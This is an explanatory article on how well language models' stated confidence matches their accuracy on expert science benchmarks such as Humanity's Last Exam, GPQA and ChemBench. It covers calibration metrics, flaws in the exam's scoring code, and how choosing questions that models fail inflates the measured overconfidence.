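# Calibration error of language models on expert-level science benchmarks

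## What does it mean for a language model to be well calibrated?

A forecaster is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Meteorologists have used this idea for decades. When they forecast a 30% chance of rain, it should rain about 30% of the time. Language models can be tested the same way, by having them answer exam questions and give the probability that each answer is correct, then comparing those probabilities with how often the answers are right. On difficult science exams, models have mostly given probabilities far higher than their accuracy.

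### Accuracy, confidence and the gap between them

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, writes "90%" as its confidence every time, and gets 40 of them right. Its *accuracy*, the share of questions it answers correctly, is 40%. Its *stated confidence*, the probability it gives, when asked, that its answer is right, is 90%. The *overconfidence gap* is average confidence minus accuracy, here 50 percentage points. The model would have been well calibrated if it had gotten 90 right, or if it had gotten the same 40 right but written "40%" each time. A model that wrote "40%" each time and got 90 right would be underconfident.

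An overconfident model can narrow the gap between its confidence and its accuracy by answering more questions correctly or by stating lower confidence, but only the second shows any improvement in self-assessment. The gap also depends on the benchmark. A model that always states 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated on a benchmark where it scores 90%, but has a 50-point gap on one where it scores 40%.

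*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gave a definition that later work on language models has adopted. If a model makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, then 80 should be correct. The definition applies to groups of answers, so a single wrong answer at 80% confidence doesn't show that a model is poorly calibrated, since one in five such answers should be wrong.

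Calibration is also separate from accuracy. Calibration error is any single number that measures the distance between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives two extreme cases, both involving a model that states 0% confidence in every answer. The model's calibration error is zero if every answer is wrong and 100% if every answer is right.

Accuracy does not distinguish abstaining from giving a confident wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that most public rankings of models mark "I don't know" as wrong, so a model that guesses at everything outscores one that abstains when unsure. Confidence scores recover some of this distinction, because a model can give its best guess and still report low confidence in it.

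Researchers get that figure from three main sources:

- *Stated confidence*, or verbalized confidence, is the percentage a model writes when the prompt asks for one.
- *Token probability* is the probability the model assigns internally to the text of its answer, such as the letter of an option (tokens are the fragments of text that a model produces one at a time).
- *Answer agreement*, or self-consistency, is the share of repeated attempts at a question that end in the same answer.

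The three signals can differ in calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that one model may have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated stated confidence, or the reverse, and they want every evaluation to specify which signal it tests. Chatbot users normally see only the text of a reply, so they can see a stated percentage but not the token probabilities.

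### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram is the standard chart for showing calibration. To draw one, a researcher sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence, such as 0% to 10%, 10% to 20%, and so on up to 100%. For each group, the researcher calculates the average confidence and the accuracy, which is the share of answers that were right. The researcher then plots each group as a point, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis.

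If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. The 100 answers in the example above form a single point at 90% confidence and 40% accuracy, 50 percentage points below the diagonal.

Guo and colleagues used such diagrams to compare a five-layer image-recognition network from 1998 with a 110-layer one from 2016 on the same set of pictures. The older network's results were close to the diagonal. The newer network recognised more pictures correctly, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The experiment predates today's chatbots and did not involve exams, but it shows that a more accurate system is not necessarily better calibrated.

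A reliability diagram does not show how many answers each group contains, as Guo and colleagues note. A model might have a few well-calibrated answers at 30%, 50% and 70%, and a thousand overconfident ones in the last group on the right. Most of the points would then lie on the line even though most of the answers were overconfident. Different boundaries between groups can also produce different-looking diagrams from the same answers, which is why *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) criticises the ad hoc way researchers in many disciplines choose them.

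### Calibration against discrimination

If Model A states 30% confidence on every question of a 100-question exam and gets 30 right, it is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence doesn't help anyone tell which answers to trust, because it is the same for right and wrong answers.

Model B also gets 30 right out of 100. It gives 90% confidence to 20 answers, and 18 of those are right. It gives 15% confidence to the other 80, and 12 of those are right. Model B is as accurate as Model A and just as well calibrated. But a chemist who acts only on its 20 confident answers will be wrong twice, and has good reason to check or discard the other 80. Model B has better *discrimination*, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

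The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Model A scores 0.5 and Model B about 0.79.

AUROC depends only on how a model's confidence figures rank its answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that a model could inflate all its confidences by the same amount and keep the same score. A model that writes 99% on every right answer and 95% on every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, but if its accuracy is 40%, it is overconfident by about 57 points. Someone who had studied this model could learn to read 95% as a sign that the answer is wrong, but a first-time user would have no reason to.

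In real data, too, confidence signals with similar calibration error can differ in how well they separate answers by accuracy. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), signals from the model's words, its internal state and the agreement between its answers all had calibration errors between 3.6 and 4.3 percentage points. But agreement had more than twice the "resolution" of the verbal signal, meaning that it was much better at sorting answers into groups with different accuracy. The pooled calibration figures come from somewhat different questions for each signal, so they are less comparable than they look. Some researchers now routinely report both properties. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which studies models that write out their reasoning before answering,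 gives AUROC alongside calibration error because one does not determine the other.

### Three science exams and two question formats

Developers seldom publish calibration figures for their models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine widely used models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They found results on dozens of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key, but none for calibration. They offer this as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. Evidence therefore has to come from the people who build and study benchmarks, three of which matter most for science.

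*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presented 2,500 very hard questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, screened to exclude those that leading models of the time could answer. According to the version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), 41% of the questions are in mathematics, 11% in biology and medicine, 9% in physics and 7% in chemistry.

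GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) has 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) cites scores of 65% for specialists in the relevant field and 34% for skilled outsiders. New models are usually tested only on the hardest part, the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. By September 2026, the best model had scored 95.45% in Vals AI's public ranking, *GPQA Diamond* (2026).

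ChemBench covers only chemistry, with 2,788 questions that test knowledge, reasoning, calculation and chemical intuition. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) lists confidence calibration among the remaining weaknesses of models that scored well overall on ChemBench.

These exams mix two formats. A *multiple-choice* question lists possible answers, and the model picks one. In a GPQA question that Vals AI reproduces, the model reads the lifetimes of two quantum states and must choose which of four energy differences is large enough to tell the states apart. An *exact-match* question has no list, so the model must produce the answer itself, often a number or a short phrase. For one such question in Humanity's Last Exam, the model must give the number of paired tendons supported by a small bone near the tail of hummingbirds.

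Every GPQA question is multiple-choice, with four options. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) counts 2,634 questions in ChemBench, about 93% of them multiple-choice. In Humanity's Last Exam, 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options each, and the rest are exact-match. Because a short answer can take several correct forms, Phan and colleagues had another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, grade the answers and accept equivalents such as a decimal in place of a fraction. They prompted models for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%, so their calibration results apply to stated confidence.

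The calibrated confidence for a blind guess depends on the question format. A model that guesses blindly gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, so its confidence should be 25%. With five or more options it should be 20% or less, and on most exact-match questions it should be close to zero. A model that guesses blindly but states 90% confidence therefore overstates its chances by 65 points on GPQA and by nearly 90 on a typical exact-match question, even though it behaves the same way on both. Comparisons of calibration between exams have to allow for this difference. The *Nature* version of Humanity's Last Exam reports higher accuracy on multiple-choice questions than on exact-match ones.

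### Why the gap matters in science

Most answers to expert-level science questions are hard for a non-expert to check, even with a search engine. On GPQA, highly skilled people from other fields scored 34%, compared with 25% for blind guessing, although they had unrestricted access to the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. A non-expert who gets an answer from a model therefore has little to go on except how sure the model appears to be.

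Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of dependence in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 people in the United States, most of whom had no special knowledge of the subjects, answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. For each answer, participants estimated the probability that the model was right. When they read the models' default explanations, participants generally overestimated the answers' accuracy. They could also barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own token probabilities. The token probabilities therefore contained usable information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey to participants.

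Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Longer explanations increased their trust in the model but did not make them better at spotting its mistakes. All three models are now old, so the figures for the models themselves should be treated as historical. The questions were general-knowledge trivia and exam items easier than those in GPQA. On harder questions, readers would presumably depend more on how the model presents its answers.

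People thought an answer was much less likely to be correct when its explanation opened with "I am not sure" than when it opened with "I am sure", whichever model had written it. A model that attaches 90% to answers with a 40% success rate is therefore likely to mislead people who trust its stated confidence. Steyvers and colleagues also simulated a model that used hesitant wording only when its token probability was low. Participants' estimates then came closer to the model's true accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers did not improve, probably because they could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing the right one.

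## How is calibration error calculated, and what can the number hide?

Researchers usually report calibration error as a single number, such as 83 or 34. Its meaning depends on how they grouped the answers and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

A model answers 1,000 questions. It states 95% confidence on 800 of them and gets 240 (30%) right. It states 60% confidence on the other 200 and gets 40 (20%) right. Its accuracy is 28% and its mean confidence is 88%, so its overconfidence gap is 60 percentage points.

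### Four formulas and one example

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, ignoring the sign and weighting each group by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |conf − acc|

Here n is the number of answers in a group, N is the total number of answers, conf and acc are the group's mean confidence and accuracy, and Σ means "add up over all groups". In the example the gaps are 65 and 40 points, so the ECE is 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 40 = 60.

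RMS (root-mean-square) calibration error, the version that Humanity's Last Exam uses, squares each gap before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

RMS error = √( Σ (n / N) × (conf − acc)² )

The RMS error in the example is √(0.8 × 65² + 0.2 × 40²) = √3,700, or 60.8. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so RMS error is never smaller than ECE on the same groups, as *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) notes. RMS error and ECE are close here because the two gaps are similar in size. They would be further apart for a model that was perfectly calibrated on half its answers and 80 points overconfident on the rest, which would have an ECE of 40 and an RMS error of 56.6.

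The Brier score needs no groups. It compares the confidence p of each answer, written as a fraction, with the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (p − y)²

A wrong answer at 95% confidence adds 0.9025 to the sum, while a right one adds 0.0025. The 560 confident mistakes account for 505 of the 570 total, and dividing the total by 1,000 gives a score of 0.57.

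AUROC, the measure of discrimination, compares every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = P(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ × P(equal confidence)

Pairing each of the 280 right answers with each of the 720 wrong ones gives 201,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 19% of them, and the two are tied in 70%. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.54, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

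The table shows what would happen if the model gave the same 1,000 answers but stated different confidences.

| Stated confidence | ECE | RMS error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on 800 answers, 60% on 200 | 60 | 60.8 | 0.570 | 0.54 |
| 100% on every answer | 72 | 72 | 0.720 | 0.50 |
| 28% on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.202 | 0.50 |
| 30% on the 800, 20% on the 200 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.54 |

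The third row shows the best-known weakness of calibration error. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can push its ECE toward zero by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. This requires a rough estimate of how hard the exam is, but no ability to tell which answers are right.

### The code behind the Humanity's Last Exam figures

Phan and colleagues calculate RMS calibration error with code from *PixMix*, an image-recognition project, using the code's default settings. For that project, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on photographs blended with fractals and other patterned pictures, then tested them on five safety properties, including calibration.

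The open-source library behind pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* contains a port of Hendrycks's calibration function. The port works as follows:

1. Sort all the answers from least to most confident.
2. Cut the sorted list into groups of 100, and add any answers left over to the last group.
3. For each group, subtract accuracy from mean confidence and square the result.
4. Weight each square by the group's share of all answers, add them up and take the square root.

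A parameter called beta, with a default of 100, sets the group size. In *HLE-Verified*, a corrected edition of the exam, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) also set beta to 100 and say their calculation follows the official code. They call beta a "smoothing parameter", but in the port it is the target group size, and the function does no smoothing. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* describes the same method, with about 100 answers per group.

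The port has no rule for ties, which can affect the result. Image classifiers produce probabilities with many decimal places, so ties are rare, but a language model asked for a percentage tends to write a round number. In the example, 800 answers are tied at 95%, and the port cuts them into eight groups in whatever order the sorting function leaves them. If that order is unrelated to correctness, about 30% of each group is correct and the ties have little effect. If all the wrong answers came first, the RMS error would be 71.7 instead of 60.8. A file sorted by subject could produce a milder version of this extreme case.

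The port also leaves out the last group because its loop stops one group early. The 100 to 199 most confident answers therefore add nothing to the sum, but they still count toward the total that the function divides by. In the example, this lowers the RMS error from 60.8 to about 57. On an exam with 2,500 questions, the missing group holds 4% of the answers, so if the gap were the same in every group, the reported error would be 98% of the true one.

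Published results suggest that the exam's own figures have the same flaw. Scale AI, which created the exam with the Center for AI Safety, has released mean confidences for a few models. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives OpenAI's o1 an accuracy of 8.0%, a mean confidence of 93% and a calibration error of 83. The overconfidence gap is therefore 85 points, and an RMS error that covers every answer can't be smaller than that gap. The calibration errors for o3-mini and o4-mini are also 2 to 3 points smaller than their gaps, which is too much for rounding to explain. Leaving out the most confident group would produce a shortfall of about this size.

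The default settings fail on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. The first 100 answers form a group and the other 98 join it, so there is only one group. The port skips the last group, so it returns a calibration error of zero for any model, however overconfident. With fewer than 100 questions, the function stops with an error message. Correcting the loop would not fully solve the problem, because a set this small also needs smaller groups. With a single group, the RMS error is just the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy, so overconfident and underconfident answers cancel out.

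Other software uses the same name for a different calculation. TorchMetrics' *Calibration Error* also has an RMS version, but it divides the confidence scale into equal intervals, 15 by default, and counts all of them. It gives 60.8 on the example, compared with the port's 57.

Calibration error also depends on how a benchmark scores responses that state no confidence. In the UK AI Security Institute's version of the exam by Phan and colleagues, the grading model is prompted to record a confidence of 100 for these responses. A model that replies "I don't know" without a percentage therefore counts as wrong and completely certain. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of stated confidence on four-option questions, instead gives refusals and unreadable responses a random answer at 25% confidence, because excluding them would favor models that refuse the hardest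 questions.

### Sample size and grouping

Even a perfectly calibrated model will have some measured calibration error. Suppose it gives 100 answers at 30% confidence. On average 30 will be right, but the typical deviation is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. Calibration error ignores whether accuracy is above or below confidence, so these chance deviations do not cancel between groups. If every group of answers were like this one, the model's RMS error would be about 4.6 points instead of zero. With 20 answers per group, it would be about 10.

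This upward bias hardly matters when a model's error is 80, but it matters a great deal when comparing two models that score 5 and 8. The bias is worse on small exams, since 198 questions split into ten groups leave about 20 in each. The Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard gives a 95% confidence interval for accuracy, at most about 2 points either way, but none for calibration error. For a model that gets half of 198 questions right, the accuracy interval would be about 7 points either way.

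Larger groups reduce noise, but they can hide real errors. Suppose a model gives 91% confidence to 100 answers that are all right, and 99% confidence to another 100, of which 90 are right. It is 9 points underconfident on the first set and 9 points overconfident on the second. If a researcher puts all answers with 90% to 100% confidence into one group, the mean confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the measured calibration error is zero. If the researcher instead sorts the answers by confidence and splits them into groups of 100, the error is 9 points. This matters for language models because so many of their stated confidences fall between 90% and 100%.

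Sorted groups have the opposite weakness, because they can span a wide range of confidence where answers are sparse. If a model rarely states low confidence, its 100 least confident answers might range from 5% to 70%, and the calculation would treat them as one group. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that the original definition of ECE didn't specify how to group answers. It finds that the choice of measure can change which calibration method ranks best, and that groups adapted to the data give more stable rankings.

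### What accuracy and calibration error show together

Most leaderboards that publish calibration error leave out mean confidence, but the other two figures set a limit on it. The overconfidence gap averages the gaps with their signs, so positive and negative gaps can cancel. ECE averages them without signs, so it is at least as large, and RMS error is at least as large as ECE. It follows that:

mean confidence ≤ accuracy + RMS error

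In the example, the upper bound on mean confidence is 28 + 60.8 = 88.8%, just above the true mean of 88%. The two are close because both groups have similar gaps between confidence and accuracy. The bound would be much looser for a model with 28% accuracy that gave 100% confidence on half its answers and 0% on the other half, regardless of whether they were right. Its mean confidence would be 50%, but its RMS error would be 54.6 points and the bound nearly 83%.

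If the exam's code leaves out the most confident group of answers, mean confidence can slightly exceed the usual upper bound of accuracy plus calibration error. On 2,500 questions, the omitted answers can raise that bound by 2 to 4 points, depending on the size of the error. For o1, accuracy plus error is 91%, and the increase is enough to account for the published mean confidence of 93%.

A second useful comparison is with a model that always states 100% confidence. Because its confidence never varies, its calibration error is 100 minus its percentage accuracy. If a new version gets 50% of answers right instead of 10%, its calibration error falls from 90 to 50, even though it still states 100% confidence in its wrong answers. A falling calibration error is therefore weak evidence of better self-assessment unless accuracy has stayed about the same or mean confidence has fallen too.

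A model's calibration error can differ greatly between benchmarks even when its confidence barely changes. Han and colleagues also tested o1 on GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems, where it got 96.4% right with a mean confidence of 100%, for a calibration error of 4. On Humanity's Last Exam, its mean confidence was slightly lower but its calibration error was 83, and nearly all of the difference in error came from its lower accuracy.

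Models with similar accuracy are easier to compare. On the leaderboard that Phan and colleagues maintain, two models both score between 46% and 47%, but one has a calibration error of 51 and the other 20. Either model would have an error of about 54 if it claimed certainty every time, which is close to the first model's actual error. The second model's mean confidence can't have been much above 70%, even with the allowance for a missing group, so it must have stated confidence well below 100% on many questions.

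Lower confidence is not necessarily more informative. Han and colleagues replaced the models' stated confidences with random numbers between 0 and 100 and recalculated the error. o1's error fell from 83 to 45. OpenAI's o3 had an error of 34 with its own confidences and 36 with random ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Its confidences were spread almost evenly from 0% to 100%, with no clear relation to accuracy. On an exam where most answers are wrong, a model can greatly lower its calibration error just by spreading out its confidence.

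Calibration error can also hide overconfidence in wrong answers when a model gets nearly every question right. A model that is always completely certain and has 95% accuracy has a calibration error of only 5 percentage points. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* raises this problem and adds the soft F1 score, which measures whether low confidence falls on the mistakes and is zero for a model that is always certain.

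### Does a high calibration error mean that a model hallucinates?

Phan and colleagues' first released results showed calibration errors above 80% and accuracy below 10%. They called this strong evidence of confabulation, or hallucination, in every model they measured.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, accepts that calibration error may loosely indicate hallucination but argues that it is not a proper measure of it. The paper uses "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood that a model produces instead of admitting uncertainty. It bases this argument on the two imaginary models described earlier, which state 0% confidence in every answer. The model that is always wrong hallucinates on every question but has no calibration error, while the one that is always right never hallucinates but has the maximum error.

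The underlying objection is that calibration error tests only the probability a model attaches to an answer after producing it, not whether the model should have answered at all. The paper argues that in many applications it would be better to withhold an answer that is probably wrong than to show it with a low probability, because some users ignore such warnings.

The two examples prove that calibration error and hallucination are different things, but they don't describe the models in the original results. When the RMS error is written as a fraction, its square can't exceed the sum of mean confidence and accuracy, because an overconfident group's squared gap is never larger than its confidence, and an underconfident group's is never larger than its accuracy. These models had an error of at least 0.8 and accuracy of at most 0.1, so their mean confidence must have been at least 0.64 − 0.1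 = 0.54, or 54%. They were giving mostly wrong answers with considerable confidence, which is close to what most people mean by hallucination.

The inference gets weaker as accuracy rises. At 40% accuracy and a calibration error of 50, the same calculation gives a minimum below zero, so it can't be used to tell how confident the model was. Even when the inference works, it requires knowing both the accuracy and the calibration error.

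Calibration error measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. To find out how often the model states falsehoods, a researcher also has to count its wrong answers and its abstentions separately.

### Why many researchers prefer the Brier score

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes. Suppose the true chance that an answer is right is q, and the model states p. Its expected Brier score is:

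q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term on the right depends only on q, so the model can't change it. The first term is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so overstating and understating confidence both make the score worse. This applies to each answer separately, without the researcher having to choose groups. ffrench-Constant and colleagues made the Brier score their main measure for these reasons. They also report the overconfidence gap with its sign, because neither the Brier score nor ECE shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

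The Brier score also rewards discrimination, which calibration error ignores. When all the answers in a group have the same confidence, the score splits exactly into three parts:

Brier score = (RMS error)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy) − resolution

Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies differ from the overall accuracy. In the example, the sum is 0.370 + 0.2016 − 0.0016 = 0.570. Miscalibration accounts for nearly two-thirds of the score. Resolution is tiny because accuracy barely differs between the model's two confidence levels (30% at one and 20% at the other). This is also why the last two rows of the table have almost the same Brier score.

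Models A and B from the previous section are equally accurate and equally well calibrated, but Model B has a lower (better) Brier score because its confidence helps to separate right answers from wrong ones. Model B scores 0.12, while Model A, which always states 30%, scores 0.21.

The middle term is a drawback because it depends on how hard the questions are. It is largest at 50% accuracy and shrinks toward zero as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. A model that gets 8% right and always states 8% confidence has a Brier score of about 0.07, while a model that gets 50% right and always states 50% scores 0.25. The second model is far more useful and just as well calibrated, but its score is more than three times as bad. It also scores worse than a model that guesses blindly on four-option questions and states 25% each time, which gets 0.1875. A Brier score is hard to interpret without the accuracy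 beside it, and comparing scores from different exams can be as misleading as comparing calibration errors.

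## What did Humanity's Last Exam find about confidence, and how far did its choice of questions shape the result?

The models tested at the launch of Humanity's Last Exam got more than 90% of the questions wrong, yet most of the models stated high confidence in their answers. But the organisers had picked the questions because leading models failed them. A model that is well calibrated in general will still look overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong, so part of the gap between confidence and accuracy comes from the choice of questions.

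### How the organisers chose the questions

About two-thirds of the 2,500 questions are in mathematics, the natural sciences and medicine. The rest cover computer science, engineering, the humanities and other subjects. About a quarter are multiple-choice, and about 14% require the model to interpret an image.

The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could co-author the paper. The submission platform tested each question on several leading models before a human reviewer saw it. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* lists GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without images. An exact-match question passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right,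 to allow for a lucky guess.

Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. If a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to alter the question, for example by changing the number of options. Reviewers with graduate degrees then cut the 13,000 questions to about 6,000, and the organisers and expert reviewers chose the public exam and a private set from those. After the release, the organisers removed questions that a web search could easily answer, and models' scores stayed about the same.

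### The prompt and the grading

Humanity's Last Exam prompts each model to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence score between 0% and 100%, in that order. The prompt doesn't mention that leading models have already answered the questions incorrectly, or that anyone will check the confidence score.

OpenAI's o3-mini then grades the answer and copies out the stated confidence. Its instructions are to allow a small margin of error in numerical answers and not to solve the problem itself. On the exam's leaderboard page, Scale AI warns that a different grading model could give slightly different results on borderline cases, such as a number that may not be precise enough.

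If a response contains no confidence score, o3-mini records 100. This can inflate the measured overconfidence, but each 1% of responses without a score raises the average confidence by at most one percentage point.

### Results at launch

The table shows the launch results from the *Nature* version of the paper. All five models are now old. The last column gives the calibration error each model would have if it had the same accuracy but always stated 100% confidence.

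| Model | Used in the filter? | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7 | 89 | 97.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1 | 84 | 95.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6 | 88 | 95.4 |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0 | 83 | 92.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5 | 73 | 91.5 |

The four models used to filter the questions have calibration errors only 7 to 12 points below those of an always-certain model. o1's mean confidence was 93%. GPT-4o's mean confidence must have been at least 76%, because the squared calibration error can't exceed mean confidence plus accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 was about as accurate as o1, but its calibration error was 10 points lower, so it probably stated lower confidence on many questions.

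Accuracy was so low because of the filter. It wasn't quite zero, because models can give different answers on different attempts and can guess some multiple-choice questions correctly. The organisers chose to keep the questions that models sometimes get right instead of filtering again. They caution that small changes in accuracy near zero are weak evidence of progress.

### How selecting mistakes creates overconfidence

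Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions, states 90% confidence every time and gets 1,000 wrong, so it is perfectly calibrated. The same model then takes an exam made up of only the 1,000 questions it got wrong. If it repeats its answers and stated confidence, its accuracy is 0%, its mean confidence is 90% and its calibration error is 90 percentage points.

Written as a formula, calibration means that, for every confidence p:

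P(right | confidence = p) = p

If the exam keeps only the questions the model got wrong, the probability of a right answer becomes zero at every level of confidence:

P(right | confidence = p, answer wrong) = 0

The calibration error is then the root mean square of the stated confidences, no matter how well they matched accuracy on the original 10,000 questions. Selecting questions by the model's confidence would not have this effect, because if an exam used only questions on which a calibrated model stated 20% confidence, the model would still get about a fifth of them right.

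A perfectly calibrated model can have a calibration error below 90 on such an exam, though. A second model might also get 9,000 of the 10,000 questions right, but state 99% confidence on 8,000 answers and 54% on the other 2,000. It would make 80 mistakes in the first group and 920 in the second, so it would also be perfectly calibrated. On an exam made of its own 1,000 mistakes, its mean confidence would be 58% and its calibration error 59. An exam selected this way measures how confident a model is when it is wrong, so it favours models with good discrimination.

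### Should a model recognise an unusually hard question?

The organisers acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". They argue that a model should still be calibrated on questions it mostly fails, by expressing uncertainty instead of confidently giving wrong answers.

Expecting low confidence is reasonable when a question looks hard. One question asks for the closed syllables in a verse of Biblical Hebrew, according to recent research on a medieval pronunciation tradition. A person who didn't know the field would give a low confidence, and a model could do the same without being told about the filter. But the filter also lets through questions that look routine and contain a trap. A well-calibrated model may state 90% on such a question because it gets nine out of ten similar-looking questions right, and nothing in the prompt marks this one as an exception.

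Models can identify some questions they have no way of answering. ffrench-Constant and colleagues included unknowable questions in their four-option test, and found that models tended to state 25% confidence on them, the success rate of a blind guess. If anything, 25% was too low, since the models were right far more often. Expert-level questions are a harder test of this ability, because they do have answers and a model can be confident in a wrong one.

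The launch models' confidence barely reflected the difficulty of Humanity's Last Exam. o1's mean confidence was 93%, only 7 points lower than on the simple mathematics problems of GSM8K, although its accuracy was 88 points lower. Han and colleagues found much the same for o3-mini, whose accuracy fell from 96% to 13% while its mean confidence fell from 100% to 96%. They take the lower confidence on harder questions as a sign that the models are "not completely uncalibrated", which is true but understates the miscalibration. o1's confidence would be reasonable only if nearly all of the exam's questions looked almost as easy as simple arithmetic problems, and the published examples look much harder than that.

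Comparing models with people could show how much recognition it is fair to expect. *GRACE* (2025) describes a benchmark that makes this comparison. Each question is a series of clues that get easier. Expert writers see which clues the models fail on and revise the question until it is hard for models but still answerable by humans. The benchmark then scores a model's confidence partly by how early humans can answer. But the writers still select for model failures, which puts the models at a disadvantage in the comparison.

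### How much of the launch result can selection explain?

About 13,000 of 70,000 attempts, or 19%, passed the filter, which gives a rough limit on how confident a well-calibrated o1 could have been on the questions that passed. Suppose o1 was well calibrated over all 70,000 and got every one of the 13,000 wrong. If it stated the same confidence each time, that confidence could be at most 81%, because it would be wrong at least 19% of the time. Varying its confidence could not raise the average on the 13,000, because a calibrated model makes fewer mistakes where it is more confident. The limit rises to about 84% if o1 got 8% of the 13,000 right, as it did on the final exam. Its actual mean confidence on the exam was 93%.

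This suggests that o1 was overconfident even before the filter removed the questions that models could answer. The calculation assumes that o1 attempted all 70,000, and that the human reviewers, who were judging quality, didn't happen to keep the questions on which it was most confident. The 81% limit is probably well above o1's actual accuracy, because reaching it would require o1 to have solved every attempt that the filter rejected, and one correct answer from any of the models was enough to reject an exact-match question.

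The choice of questions could still account for a large part of o1's 85-point overconfidence gap, so the gap is a poor estimate of how overconfident o1 was on ordinary expert questions. Researchers could test this directly by collecting the same models' confidence on the roughly 57,000 attempts the filter rejected and calculating calibration over the whole pool.

When the organisers tested the four filter models again, the models got only 2.7% to 8.0% of the questions right. Most of their failures were therefore stable, since a model that had failed through random variation in its answers should have done much better on the second test. Their high confidence did not mean that they would usually get these questions right on another attempt.

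### Do other models share the same mistakes?

The selection effect is most direct for the models used to filter the questions, but other models of the time had similar calibration errors. In the launch paper, Phan and colleagues report results for three models that were not used in the filtering. xAI's Grok 2 had an accuracy of 3.0% and a calibration error of 87, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had 6.6% and 82, and o3-mini, tested on text questions only, had 13.4% and 80.

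Being used to filter the questions lowered a model's accuracy, but apparently not by much. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) lists 5.5% for Llama 3.2 90B and 4.7% for Qwen2-VL-72B, two generally weaker models that the filter didn't use. GPT-4o, which the filter did use, got 2.3% on the text questions. A difference of about 3 points in accuracy changes a very confident model's calibration error by about 3 points, which is small compared with an error of 89 points.

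Sharma, Nadela and Matteson later found a similar pattern in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, which estimated the ability of 29 models from their answers to the exam's text-only multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o's estimate was unusually low and had a wide margin of uncertainty. They suggest that its responses were atypically poor or inconsistent. Using GPT-4o to filter the questions would also produce such responses.

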